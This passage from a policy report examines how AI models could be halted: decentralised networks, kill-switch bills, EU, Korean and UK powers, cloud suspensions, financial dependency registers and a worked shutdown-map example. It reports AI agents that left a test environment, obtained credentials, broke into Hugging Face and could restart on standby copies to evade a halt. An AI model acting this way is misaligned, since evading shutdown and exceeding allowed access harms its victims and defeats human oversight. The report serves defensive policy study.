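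A fully peer-to-peer network would have no central server to seize. New machines could join without approval, and the others would check their work with cryptographic proofs. If a machine failed or the police switched it off, the rest would reorganise, continue and bring a replacement up to date. People who build these systems call this the "no off-switch" problem, and Kryś and colleagues report that they have no clear solution.

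Running a finished model this way, called decentralised inference, is also possible in principle, but it is slow for a large model. A gaming graphics card with 24 GB of memory can hold only a small part of Mistral Large 4, so even the 4-bit version would need at least 26 cards. If the cards are in different homes, each word must pass through all 26 in turn. With a delay of 50 milliseconds per step, one word takes 1.3 seconds and a 500-word answer takes about 11 minutes. The network could work on many answers at once, so the delay would hinder a live conversation more than a criminal task left to run overnight.

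When Kryś and colleagues published their paper in July 2025, the largest models trained across continents had around 10 billion parameters, about a hundredth of Mistral Large 4's total. They did worse on tests than conventionally trained models of similar size. No training network was yet fully decentralised. Start-ups working on decentralised training had raised around $145 million, and one of them, Prime Intellect, hoped to match OpenAI's o3 model by the end of the year.

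The networks have had more than a year to grow since then, so those figures are a poor guide to their present size. But Mistral trained Mistral Large 4, one of the strongest open-weight models of late 2026, on about 3,800 Nvidia chips in its own European data centres, not on a volunteer network. As long as companies publish models like this, anyone who wants a model that nobody can switch off can download one. Decentralised training would matter more if those companies stopped publishing their weights, a possibility that Kryś and colleagues also raise.

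### The case for spreading models out

Open-weight models are appealing partly because they are hard to halt. In *Why Mistral's 1T model is a hedge against lock-in* (Ortiz, 2026), Mistral's chief scientist, Guillaume Lample, says companies can build their cyber defences on open weights without fearing that the model will suddenly disappear. Fable 5 had disappeared for its customers in June. A bank with its own copy of a model can keep using it during a dispute between a foreign government and the developer, or during an outage at a cloud company the bank does not use.

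Mistral profits from this argument, but others besides its customers also benefit. Hugging Face could analyse July's intrusion quickly because it had an open-weight model to use when commercial models blocked its requests.

There is also a political argument. If everyone depends on models that a few companies control, a government with influence over those companies could cut off a newspaper, an opposition party or a whole country. The order against Fable 5 was meant to protect security, but it took the model away from the citizens of every US ally in one evening. Kryś and colleagues discuss cheap, collectively owned models as one protection against such dependence. Barnett and colleagues, who want governments to be able to halt dangerous AI everywhere, also count extreme concentration of power among the risks of advanced AI, and acknowledge that their own proposals would greatly expand government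 authority.

Dispersion can also limit how many people a shutdown affects. If one company's copy is misbehaving, stopping it interrupts only that company's users, whereas withdrawing Fable 5 interrupted everyone who used it. But if the model is dangerous wherever it runs, officials would want to stop every copy, which would disrupt just as many people and require far more orders.

If models outside anyone's control lag far behind the best ones and defences improve in the meantime, Kryś and colleagues think governments may not need to intervene. Kimi K3.1 Pro's three-point gap in October suggests that defenders cannot count on much time, although a general index is a poor measure of any particular danger. The benefits of dispersion may well outweigh the loss of control for models that do harm roughly in proportion to how widely people misuse them, but the balance changes if a single surviving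 copy can cause a catastrophe.

### What still works against scattered copies

Services under attack can defend themselves without finding where the model is running. Hugging Face shut out OpenAI's agents by closing flaws and replacing stolen credentials, and the same steps would have worked against agents running on Kimi or Mistral. An agent that demands money also needs an account to receive it, which a bank can freeze. These measures limit the harm, but the agent can still attack other targets.

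Cloud companies can shut down the copies they host once they know which customer is responsible. Such takedowns do not have to be complete to be useful, as long as they outpace the attacker. Suppose an attacker increases the number of running copies by 15 per cent a day:

- if hosts then shut down 10 per cent of them each day, the number changes by a factor of 1.15 × 0.9 = 1.035 and doubles in about 20 days;
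- if they shut down 20 per cent, the factor is 1.15 × 0.8 = 0.92 and the number halves in a little over 8 days.

Faster detection would lower the second number in each product, but only for copies on rented machines, since cloud companies cannot shut down the attacker's own hardware. Identity checks at cloud companies would lower the first number by making it harder for the attacker to rent replacements.

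If the host of a known site refuses to help, officials can also block the site's network connections, although a single missed route can defeat the block. If copies were spread over hundreds of sites, officials would have to repeat this at each one.

Finding large clusters before an emergency would make all of this faster. Barnett and colleagues think governments are technically ready to track shipments of AI chips and to inspect and monitor data centres. This matters most for chips outside the hyperscalers, since the five largest owners already hold 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Smaller machines are a much harder problem, because the technology for monitoring personal computers is immature and using it would intrude on people who have done nothing wrong. Barnett and colleagues hope governments can leave such computers alone, unless sufficiently advanced models have already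 spread to them.

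## Who has the legal power to order a halt

No American law written for AI gives an official the power to stop a running model because it is causing harm. When the US government wanted Claude Fable 5 withdrawn in June 2026, it used an export control. The European Union, South Korea and a few other governments have AI laws that provide for some kind of halt, and legislators in Washington, Sacramento and London have proposed stronger ones. Nearly all of these measures apply to the company that makes, sells or uses a model, and the company that owns the machines it runs on usually has no duty to act.

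### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require large AI companies to be able to stop a model from answering, cut off its users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the model down. In an emergency, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to do any of these things. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' break-in at Hugging Face.

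The bill covers models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop. A company has to comply if it operates such a model, offers it through a hosted service or similar interface, and earns at least $500 million a year from it.

Before issuing an order, the secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determine that one of these incidents had occurred:

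- somebody or something interfered with a lawful instruction to shut the model down;
- the model did something unintended that killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million of economic damage;
- the model concealed a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system;
- the model pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

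Only the second item requires harm. An agent that changed its own safety settings without permission would qualify even if it damaged nothing. But if a criminal were using an obedient model to prepare an attack on a hospital, the secretary might have to wait until the attack had killed ten people. The requirement that the order be "proportionate" should prevent the most excessive responses to trivial incidents, but it does not help with an attack that has not happened yet.

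The bill does not clearly cover either of the summer's two emergencies. When the government acted against Fable 5, nobody had shown that it had caused any of the incidents the bill covers. The Hugging Face intrusion looks like an obvious loss of control, but the bill excludes anything that happens in structured testing, and OpenAI's agents were taking a test. The government could reply that the agents had left the test environment. It would have more trouble explaining how the bill applies to nearly all of them, because they ran on an internal research model and the bill covers technology that a company offers to others. The draft is dated 13 July, a week before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own agents, so its drafters could not have had that case in mind. The secretary could revise the definitions of covered companies and models each year.

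The bill is more thorough about verification. A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and activity records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. Officials would then check compliance through an audit, remote data or a site visit. Disobeying could cost up to $20 million a day, more than 14 times the average daily revenue of a company that just met the $500 million threshold.

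The company could petition the secretary within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. The secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, points out that the bill sets neither a time limit on the order nor conditions for bringing the model back.

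The bill has not become law. Lieu, the new chair of the House Democratic caucus, wants Congress to pass it in the short session before newly elected members take their seats, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). He has acknowledged that the bill as written does not cover open-weight models (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, August 2026). Someone who downloads such a model and runs it privately would not meet the definition of a covered company in any case.

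### Other American measures

Feldgoise and colleagues list three other recent proposals for AI kill switches: Senate bill 5417, a House bill from Representative Tom Kean of New Jersey, and an executive order that Governor Gavin Newsom of California issued on 18 September 2026. The two bills have not become law either. Newsom's order is meant to speed up independent oversight and advance the creation of a kill switch. A governor can direct state agencies by executive order but would normally need a statute to fine or shut down a private company.

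California's legislature passed S.B. 1047 in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut down a model and every derivative under their control, and to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

Executive Order 14,409 is in force but gives nobody the power to halt a model. President Trump signed it about a week before the action against Fable 5. It directs officials to design a voluntary arrangement under which the government could examine new frontier models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The same section expressly rules out using it to require licences or advance approval. Perez adds that the order divides AI security work among five senior officials without putting any of them in charge. In September, six companies signed a voluntary White House accord on controls and audits,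 which also contains nothing about halting a model.

State laws deal mainly with reporting. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require developers to report serious safety incidents, and to do so within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Neither law gives the official who receives the report the power to stop the model.

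The one binding American requirement that Perez found concerns the labelling of AI output. Under California's AI Transparency Act, if a company licenses an image generator, for example, and modifies it so that it can no longer mark its output as AI-made, the developer must revoke the licence within 96 hours of discovering the change, and the company must then stop using the system. No similar rule would apply to the company in the Brown University scenario, whose modified model was extorting money from hospitals.

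### Withdrawal in Europe and emergency shutdown in South Korea

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to include a "stop" button or a similar way to halt the system in a safe state. When a bank uses a high-risk system to decide who gets a loan, for example, the supplier must build the stop function and the bank must assign someone who can use it. If the bank has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend its use and inform the supplier and the national authority.

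A national market surveillance authority, which polices the safety of products on sale, can order the supplier to correct an AI system, withdraw it from the market or recall it, but no public official can shut the system down directly. A recall can include disabling systems that customers already use. The authority sets a deadline of at most 15 working days, and if the supplier does not comply, the authority can itself ban or withdraw the system. Three weeks may be reasonable for a biased loan system, but OpenAI's agents began extracting data from Hugging Face and were shut out within 58 hours.

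The European Commission has a separate power to require the developer of a general-purpose model, such as Claude or GPT, to restrict, withdraw or recall it. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. This power is the closest European equivalent to the US government's order on Fable 5. Like that order, it works only if the developer can still withdraw the model.

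Responsibility can also move to a company with less control. Under Article 25, a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes over the original supplier's legal duties. The original supplier must give the new one information and technical access, but Perez notes that the Act requires this help for proving compliance, not for stopping the system in an emergency.

A 2020 South Korean law lets the head of any central government agency ask a developer, service provider or user to activate an emergency shutdown if necessary to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. But the government can only recommend that companies build a shutdown function, so a company that receives a request may have no way to carry it out.

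Perez doubts that the Korean system would work in a real emergency, because the power is spread across the whole central government and no organisation is dedicated to it. Letting any agency act could save time if the first one to notice the danger also knew whom to contact, but it would probably cause delays if three agencies sent different instructions to the same company. A newer Korean AI law, in force since January 2026, lets the science minister order a company to stop breaking its safety rules, but only after an investigation.

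### Britain's dispute over data centres

Lord Clement-Jones proposed a more direct power in amendment 84 to Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. SecurityLab (2026), a Russian security news site, reports that the amendment would let a minister order the shutdown of a widely deployed AI system or an entire data centre. The minister could use this power only against a catastrophic risk, such as a large-scale failure of vital services, serious damage to national security or severe harm to large numbers of people.

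Data centre owners and AI suppliers would have to prepare the technical means to carry out an order, keep a secure line to the government and hold regular drills. Failing to prepare could be a crime, with up to two years in prison in the worst cases. The government would have to report to Parliament within seven days of using the power, and the operator could challenge it in the High Court. A restart would first require a review of the incident and steps to prevent another one.

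The government refused to support shutting whole data centres when the House of Lords debated the amendment on 1 September. It argued that the bill already allows the authorities to order a regulated organisation to stop using a dangerous model and isolate it. It also thought that closing a site would be too crude, because AI systems often run in several data centres and countries, and many unrelated services would lose their machines. Nobody put the amendment to a vote at that stage. On 14 September, Hale (2026) reported in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* that the government had rejected calls for a kill switch.

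Google's London failure the following month supported the objection to closing whole sites, since the loss of one building disrupted banks, courts and hospitals. Clement-Jones's amendment also covers individual AI systems, though, and the objection does not apply to those. The secure line and the drills would be useful even if a minister could never close a building. The government's alternative could work well where the regulated organisation controls the model, but a landlord that only supplies space and electricity may have to turn off a tenant's racks to isolate anything.

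| | AI Kill Switch Act | EU AI Act, withdrawal powers | South Korea, emergency shutdown | British amendment 84 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may order a halt | Secretary of Homeland Security | National authority, or the Commission for general-purpose models | Head of any central agency | A minister |
| Evidence needed | A listed incident has occurred | An official finding of risk or non-compliance | Imminent harm to life or body | Catastrophic risk |
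| Who must act | Large company that operates the model and offers it to others | Supplier or other operator | Developer, service provider or user | Data centre or AI supplier |
| Time allowed | No fixed deadline | Up to 15 working days for an AI system | No fixed deadline | Preparation and drills beforehand |
| Review | Petition within 48 hours, then an appeals court | Commission can review national measures | Recipient may refuse for good cause | High Court; report to Parliament |
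| Restart | No conditions | No specific procedure | No conditions | Review and preventive steps first |
| Status | Bill | Law | Law | Debated, no vote |

None of the four is aimed at internet carriers or electricity companies. An official who needed such a company to act would have to find the power in another law. Colgan and colleagues found the same difficulty with disconnecting a data centre from the grid.

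### What 1,213 incidents show about missing powers

Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding stopping requirements in only seven. Three apply to an AI system in operation: the EU AI Act, the older Korean law and a Vietnamese law that took effect in March 2026. The other four let somebody suspend a service, stop the spread of illegal content or revoke a licence.

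To find out what happens in practice, Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classified 1,400 incidents by the same written rules. For each incident, they recorded what had stopped the AI system or, if nothing had, whether it could have been stopped. Perez decided in advance how disagreements would be settled, and he judged many of the hardest cases himself. After he excluded incidents in which AI played only a minor part, 1,213 remained.

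Nothing stopped the system in 972 of them, or 80 per cent. The other 241 break down as follows.

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A private organisation's decision, such as a developer withdrawing a product | 76 |
| An order from a government agency or executive | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cutting it off | 34 |
| An automatic technical cutoff | 32 |

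The 80 per cent figure partly reflects how Perez defines a stop. In 2016 a security robot in a Californian shopping mall knocked into a small child and kept patrolling. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but Perez does not count this as a stop because the harm was already over. The database also collects cases where something went wrong, so it is unlikely to include a halt that prevented any harm from occurring.

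In 340 of the 972 cases, somebody could have stopped the system and did not. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but by Perez's classification, legal authority was missing in 506 cases and technology in 126. For example, the American program COMPAS kept scoring defendants' risk of reoffending for years after critics documented its errors. Turning it off was technically easy, but no institution was responsible for deciding whether to.

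The pattern reverses for agentic systems, which Perez defines as those that pursue a goal over several steps with little supervision. Technology was missing in 30 of the 35 agentic cases and legal authority in five. This is weak evidence that a law giving officials the power to halt software agents would accomplish little until somebody built the means, because 23 of the 30 cases involved vehicles or robots and only six involved software agents. A car that fails to recognise a lorry needs better sensors or software to stop itself in time. OpenAI, by contrast, had both the authority and the technical means to stop its agents in June, and decided not to.

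The legal share is uncertain too. Perez's rules automatically classify deepfakes and similar material spread through online platforms as a legal gap, and Claude cited that rule in 331 of the 506 cases. Someone who thinks the main obstacle is detecting such material would classify many of those cases as technical. The two models also agreed only 60 per cent of the time on whether a stop had been possible. When Perez rechecked 24 difficult cases on which they had agreed, he changed five. The finding that most recorded harms were not halted is much more reliable than the division between legal and technical causes.

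### Objections to a government switch

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier and Klaassen (2026) object that it remains dangerously unclear who would trigger a kill switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified.

The AI Kill Switch Act gives the decision to the secretary, who must consult two other officials, but all three work for the same president. An administration that wanted to punish a company, or silence a popular chatbot before an election, would face no independent check until after the halt. Clement-Jones's amendment also lacks an independent check before a halt, though ministers would have to explain themselves to Parliament within a week.

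Courts can correct a bad order, but perhaps not quickly enough. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government banned deepwater drilling for six months. A judge blocked the ban because it treated every rig as equally dangerous. The government withdrew it and issued another with the same effect, and an appeals court later ruled that this was not contempt of court. An AI developer could similarly win its case and still have its model switched off by a second order.

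Perez proposes that every order expire after a short period unless the government shows again that it is necessary. The government would also have to state its reasons, specify the activity to be stopped, limit disruption to other users and set conditions for resuming. These rules would have helped in June, when the dispute over Fable 5 began without written evidence or agreed conditions for the model's return.

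Much of the relevant evidence comes from the developer, which loses money if its model stops. Perez therefore wants outside evaluators to have a legal right to examine models and challenge the developer's findings. He also proposes that a credible warning from a hospital or bank using a model should oblige the authorities to investigate and give a reasoned decision by a deadline. These checks take time, so the authorities may still have to issue an emergency order first and investigate more fully while the model is off.

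When the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, aircraft already in the air could continue to their next planned landing. An AI order could similarly let a hospital finish a task or switch to a backup, if the delay was not itself dangerous. The grounding also offers a precedent for the restart. The agency set no date for the fleet's return and lifted the order 20 months later, after specifying the repairs that each aircraft needed before it could fly again.

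The power to order a halt also gives attackers a new target, since someone who can impersonate the government could turn off a model used by millions of people. Perez wants companies to verify both the sender and the sender's authority before acting. The first demand to withdraw Fable 5 came by telephone, and a company that routinely obeyed such calls would be easy to fool. Officials and developers need to agree before an emergency on a secure way to authenticate orders, or checking the order will delay the halt.

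These safeguards answer much of Frazier's objection to a badly defined power, but export controls would remain available if Congress passed the AI Kill Switch Act. An administration that could not show a listed incident might use them again to halt a model. To make the new limits reliable, Congress would also have to restrict the use of other powers for the same purpose. Rejecting the bill would not prevent abuse either, because the government has already halted a model without it.

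### Whether any law reaches the cloud host

Perez found no AI law in force directed at the servers a model runs on, the chips inside them or the power supply. The proposals go a little further. S.B. 1047 would have required some operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut them down, and the British amendment would apply to data centres directly.

Amazon operates and sells the models in Bedrock, so the AI Kill Switch Act could cover it if it earned enough from them. The Act would probably not cover CoreWeave when it only rents machines to OpenAI. A cloud company could therefore have to obey an order about a model it sells but have no duty to stop the same model on servers it rents to a customer.

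This gap is harmless if the developer cooperates. If the developer refuses, or an agent has taken over its account, the host may be the only company able to stop the machines quickly. Perez proposes an emergency power to give orders directly to computing providers, model-hosting services and the gateways that carry agents' requests to their tools. He would also require all the companies involved in running an agent to agree on a shutdown plan before deployment.

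Older law can fill some of the gap. American courts have authorised takedowns of botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers that criminals control remotely, even when the defendants were known only as John Doe. They did so for the Waledac botnet in 2010 and Coreflood in 2011. A court might similarly order a cloud company to disconnect an agent whose owner nobody had identified. Investigators would first have to find the machines and persuade a judge, and the agent would keep running in the meantime.

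Without a legal order, a halt depends on the companies involved agreeing to it. In 2008 and 2009, security firms, internet service providers and the organisations that manage web addresses worked together to contain the Conficker worm. One participant later said that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". Those companies had good reason to oppose the worm, but Amazon, Google and Microsoft would be less eager to switch off Claude because all three have invested in its developer.

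### Suspension under a cloud contract

A cloud company can often halt a deployment without waiting for a court. AWS's standard customer agreement has long allowed it to suspend a customer immediately on notice if the customer's use threatens the security of AWS or anyone else. An agent attacking hospitals from a rented server would clearly meet that condition. AWS would need only enough evidence to satisfy itself, and the customer would have to dispute the suspension afterwards.

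In January 2021, AWS used its contractual rights to suspend the social network Parler, after violent posts appeared there around the attack on the US Capitol. AWS gave Parler about a day's notice, and no court had examined whether the suspension was justified before it took effect. Parler sued and asked for its service to be restored, but the judge refused the request on 21 January, ten days after Parler went offline.

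Perez found 34 cutoffs by platforms and cloud providers, nearly as many as the 41 court orders. He counted the two kinds of company together, so his figures do not show how often cloud hosts acted, and they do not measure speed. They do show that private infrastructure companies already stop harmful AI systems without waiting for an AI law.

A host that has the right to suspend a customer is not obliged to use it. Anthropic's and OpenAI's contracts with their hosts are worth many billions of dollars and probably differ from the standard terms. Suspending either company by mistake could expose the host to a very large claim for damages, and even a justified suspension would cut off the developer's innocent customers. A host may therefore act within minutes against an unknown customer with a stolen credit card, but spend hours consulting lawyers before suspending a leading AI company.

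Courts can also reverse a company's decision to block someone. When LinkedIn tried to block hiQ, a firm that automatically collected information from its public pages, hiQ obtained a court order against the block. LinkedIn won after more than five years, mainly on the basis of its user agreement. Developers and hosts can reduce this uncertainty by agreeing in advance which evidence permits a suspension, who can approve it at night and how narrow it must be. A legislature could also protect a host from damages when it carries out an authenticated government order in good faith.

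## What a regulator's dependency map would have to contain

An official with the legal power to halt a model still needs to know which companies to send the order to, and what else will stop when they comply. A dependency map would supply that information by recording which services, companies and facilities rely on which others, and for what. European financial regulators have been collecting something similar since 2025, although their aim is to keep banks running.

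### The register that European financial firms keep

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers, stock exchanges and other financial firms since January 2025. It requires each firm to keep a register of information, a set of linked tables covering all its contracts for technology services. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2956* (2024) sets out every column. The most important are these:

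| Subject | What the firm records |
|---|---|
| Contract | Start and end dates, yearly cost, days of notice needed to end it |
| Supplier | Legal name, identity code, country of headquarters, parent company |
| Location | The countries that the service comes from and that hold and process the data |
| Supply chain | A rank for each supplier: 1 for the direct supplier, 2 for its subcontractor, and so on |
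| Business function | Whether it is critical, and how many hours the firm allows for restoring it |
| Reliance | One of four levels, from "not significant" to "full reliance" |
| Replacement | How hard the supplier would be to replace, and whether the firm has an exit plan |

Suppose a bank buys fraud-checking software from a company that uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock. The software company has rank 1 and Amazon rank 2. Anthropic, which supplies the model to Amazon, would probably have rank 3.

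Four keys link the tables: the contract number, the companies' identity codes, a code for the business function, and the type of service. A supervisor with the registers of many firms can therefore start from one supplier and find the firms that list it, what they use it for, and how badly each would suffer without it. This search would help most in planning a halt.

When a contract ends, the firm also records why, and one standard reason is a supervisor's request. Such a request could stop banks from using a model, but the model would keep running for everyone else.

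### How the EU chose its critical suppliers

Three EU authorities, for banking, insurance and securities markets, used the registers to decide which technology suppliers to oversee directly. The securities authority, ESMA, describes the process in *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). The authorities collected the registers, then assessed each supplier's importance to the financial system, its role in critical functions and how easily customers could replace it. They notified the suppliers they considered critical, which could object before the decision became final.

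The European Supervisory Authorities designated 19 companies as critical ICT third-party providers on 18 November 2025. Reuters' *Amazon, Google named by EU among 'critical' tech providers for finance industry* (2025) lists Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft among them. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* also lists Oracle, SAP and Deutsche Telekom.

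The European Banking Authority leads the oversight of all 19. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) says that a lead overseer can demand information, carry out inspections and make recommendations, and that DORA provides for fines in some circumstances. None of these is a power to halt a model. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) adds that the list includes some EU subsidiaries but that regulators' control over cloud providers could still be limited. A subsidiary that signs contracts in Europe may be unable to stop a model if its American parent operates the control plane.

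OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list. At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, officials indicated that specialist AI developers would probably meet the criteria in future. AI companies have shown interest in joining, according to Marc Andries, the joint oversight director for DORA, but the authorities have set no timetable. They can learn from a bank's register that the bank uses Claude, but until they designate Anthropic, they cannot use their oversight powers to make it explain where Claude runs.

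### Britain's four designations

The UK Treasury designated its first critical third parties from 13 July 2026. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) lists subsidiaries of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. All four groups are also on the EU's list.

| | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Critical suppliers so far | 19 | 4 |
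| Who designates them | Three EU financial authorities | The Treasury, usually on regulators' advice |
| Who oversees them | European Banking Authority | Bank of England and two other regulators, jointly |
| Main powers | Information, inspections, recommendations | Information, resilience assessments, binding rules |
| OpenAI or Anthropic included | No | No |

Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026) describes a rolling programme, with more designations to come. The law sets no limit on the number of designations, according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. The Treasury could therefore add an AI developer without a new Act of Parliament if a failure at the developer could threaten financial stability or confidence in the financial system.

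British oversight covers only the services that these companies provide to finance. When part of Google's London region lost power in October 2026, courts and hospitals had trouble as well as banks, but a map built under this regime would show only the banks. Insurance Journal's *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU* (2026) reported that British and EU regulators agreed in January 2026 to cooperate on overseeing critical suppliers. Neither side therefore has to work from its own list alone.

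### What the registers leave out

Some registers contain errors. In a 2024 trial, nearly 1,000 firms submitted registers, and only 6.5 per cent passed all 116 data quality checks, while half of the rest failed five or more (ESMA, 2024). Firms took part on a best-effort basis before DORA applied, and the authorities have since become stricter. Linklaters' *EU says good quality DORA registers are within reach* reports that the authorities planned to reject any register that lacked the firm's own identity code and to send back those that lacked suppliers' codes.

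Even an accurate register usually lists only direct suppliers. BaFin, the German financial supervisor, explains that firms have to list subcontractors only for services that support critical or important functions. If a bank does not consider its programming assistant critical, it can list the company that sold the assistant and leave out the developer of the model it runs on. An official planning to halt that model could not tell from the register that the bank uses it. For critical functions, the bank has to list the subcontractors whose failure would disrupt the service, but it depends on its direct supplier to identify them.

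DORA also defines a supply chain as a series of contracts, so a technical link inside one company is not part of it. A German bank can truthfully record that Amazon stores and processes its data in Germany, although some of the tools for managing the bank's account depend on systems in Virginia. Outages have repeatedly revealed such links, which no contract would have shown.

Several fields are too coarse for an emergency. Firms give locations by country, not by region or data centre. They enter any recovery target under an hour as one hour, so a payment system that can be down for five minutes looks the same as one that can be down for fifty. No field holds the name of an AI model, so an official could find which banks buy from Anthropic but not which of them use the model in question. Firms may add their own information, and supervisors could encourage them to add this.

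Banks may not have the missing details either. *Cloud Reassurance* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2024), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, cites a 2023 US Treasury finding that many financial institutions struggled to obtain and understand information about the risks of cloud services. They lacked details of shared software, the results of resilience tests and timely reports on outages.

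### What a halt needs in addition

Someone halting a model has to trace it to every copy and then to everyone who uses it. A financial register is organised in the other direction, from a customer back to its suppliers. Halting a model requires six kinds of information that DORA covers only partly or not at all.

| Field | What to record |
|---|---|
| Copies | Who operates each group of copies, on whose cloud account, and in which region and zone |
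| Credentials and tools | Which accounts, keys and outside services the model's agents can use, and who can cancel them |
| Means of halting | The command or procedure, the control plane and login system it needs, and a backup route |
| Restart rules | Where the router sends requests when copies fail, and what starts replacements |
| Contacts | A post staffed at all hours, a person there with authority to act, and a way to authenticate orders |
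| Users who would suffer | Hospitals, banks and utilities that rely on the model, what they would use instead, and how long switching takes |

Each entry also needs a date and the name of whoever last checked it.

The means of halting takes the most work to record properly, because each step can depend on another system. A developer might withdraw a model with one command, but an engineer has to log in to give it. The login may need a code sent by text message, and the login system may run in the same region as the model. The developer should trace these dependencies until they reach a step a person can take without any of the systems already on the list. If there is no such step, the developer needs to build a second way to halt the model before an emergency.

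The credentials field is the hardest to keep complete, because agents can obtain new credentials, as OpenAI's agents did in July. A developer can list the access it deliberately gives its agents and the companies that can cancel that access, but during a halt it will have to search for any other access the agents have.

Outsiders have even less information. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, complained in September 2026 that agents were loose in American networks and "nobody can see them or verify who built them" (McEachran, 2026, *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*). A bill he supports, the Stop Rogue AI Act, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write standards for controlling agents. If those standards included a common way for agents to identify their operators, a company attacked by an agent would know whom to call, at least when the agent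 was using its real identity.

To identify the users whom a shutdown would harm, regulators could ask hospitals and utilities to rate their reliance on the model using DORA's four levels. The developer often cannot supply this information because a hospital may use the model through another company's software, and only that company knows who its customers are.

### A small worked example

Suppose a developer's model runs in four places:

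- the developer rents machines on Cloud A and Cloud B, and its own service sends users' requests to copies on both;
- Cloud A also runs copies of its own, which it sells through its marketplace;
- a security company with a private licence runs copies on racks in a colocation building.

An agent has locked the security company's staff out of their own system, so only the building's operator can stop those copies.

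The dependency map can be drawn as a graph, with a point for each group of copies and an arrow from that point to everything the group needs to keep working. Each cloud has one region.

| Group of copies | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Developer's copies on Cloud A | Developer's service, Region A |
| Developer's copies on Cloud B | Developer's service, Region B |
| Marketplace copies | Cloud A's marketplace, Region A |
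| Licensed copies | The racks in the colocation building |

A group of copies stops when someone cuts off at least one of the things it depends on. The developer's copies on Cloud B, the marketplace copies and the licensed copies share no dependencies, so each group needs its own cut, and a complete halt takes at least three.

Three cuts are also enough. One of them has to be turning off the racks, and three different pairs would complete the halt:

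| Cuts made along with the racks | What stops besides the model |
|---|---|
| Developer and marketplace both withdraw the model | Nothing |
| Developer withdraws the model; Cloud A disconnects its region | Every other service in Region A |
| Both clouds disconnect their regions | Every other service in both regions |

Turning off the racks also stops anything else the security company runs on them, which is the only disruption the first pair causes to other services. The third pair uses no more cuts but could take thousands of unrelated organisations offline.

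A complete halt takes the model away from everyone who relies on it, whichever cuts officials choose. A hospital might use the developer's service to sort referral letters and be able to hand the work back to its staff at once. A bank that buys the model through the marketplace might use it to check payments and need an hour to restore its older software. An official who knew this would call the bank before ordering the halt, and might give it the hour if the danger allowed.

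Now suppose the map omits one link, the security company's account on Cloud B, where standby copies start automatically if the racks fail. The official chooses the first pair of cuts and has the racks turned off. Every copy on the map stops, but a few minutes later the agent is running again on Cloud B.

With the link included, the graph has a fifth group, the standby copies, which need the security company's account and Region B. Three cuts can still stop everything, but only if they are the racks and both regions. Four narrow cuts would also stop everything: the developer and the marketplace would each withdraw the model, Cloud B would suspend the security company's account, and the building's operator would turn off the racks. Officials should therefore look for the combination that does the least damage, which may not be the one with the fewest cuts.

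The order matters as well. If Cloud B suspends the account before the racks go off, the standby copies never start.

A fuller graph would also include the programs that agents have started on other companies' computers. Each would need a cut of its own.

### Finding out who rents the machines

Cloud companies can supply some of the missing links, but they often know little about what customers run. Pendleton and colleagues explain that large businesses may design their most important systems with the cloud company, which then knows those systems in depth. Other customers rent machines and set them up alone, which leaves the cloud company with much less information, such as bills and patterns of network traffic.

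Customer verification would at least establish who the customer is. Before renting out a large number of AI chips, a cloud company could check the customer's legal identity, record an emergency contact, and ask whether the customer plans to run a frontier model. It could ask again if the customer's use grew sharply.

A dependency map could copy DORA's use of standard company codes. Banks identify most suppliers by these codes, so a regulator can match a supplier across two registers even if they spell its name differently. If cloud companies collected the same codes from customers who rent many AI chips, a regulator could add up each customer's rentals across clouds and notice one that had spread them out to avoid attention. A customer could still hide by renting through several companies it had set up, and the regulator would then have to find out who owned them.

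More basically, verification identifies the customer, who may not be the person or agent using the machines. A perfect identity check at Modal in July would have led investigators to the customer whose machines the agents had used, not to OpenAI, and they would still have needed records of who had connected to the machines. Verified contacts would mainly have helped Modal reach that customer quickly.

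### Learning missing links from incidents

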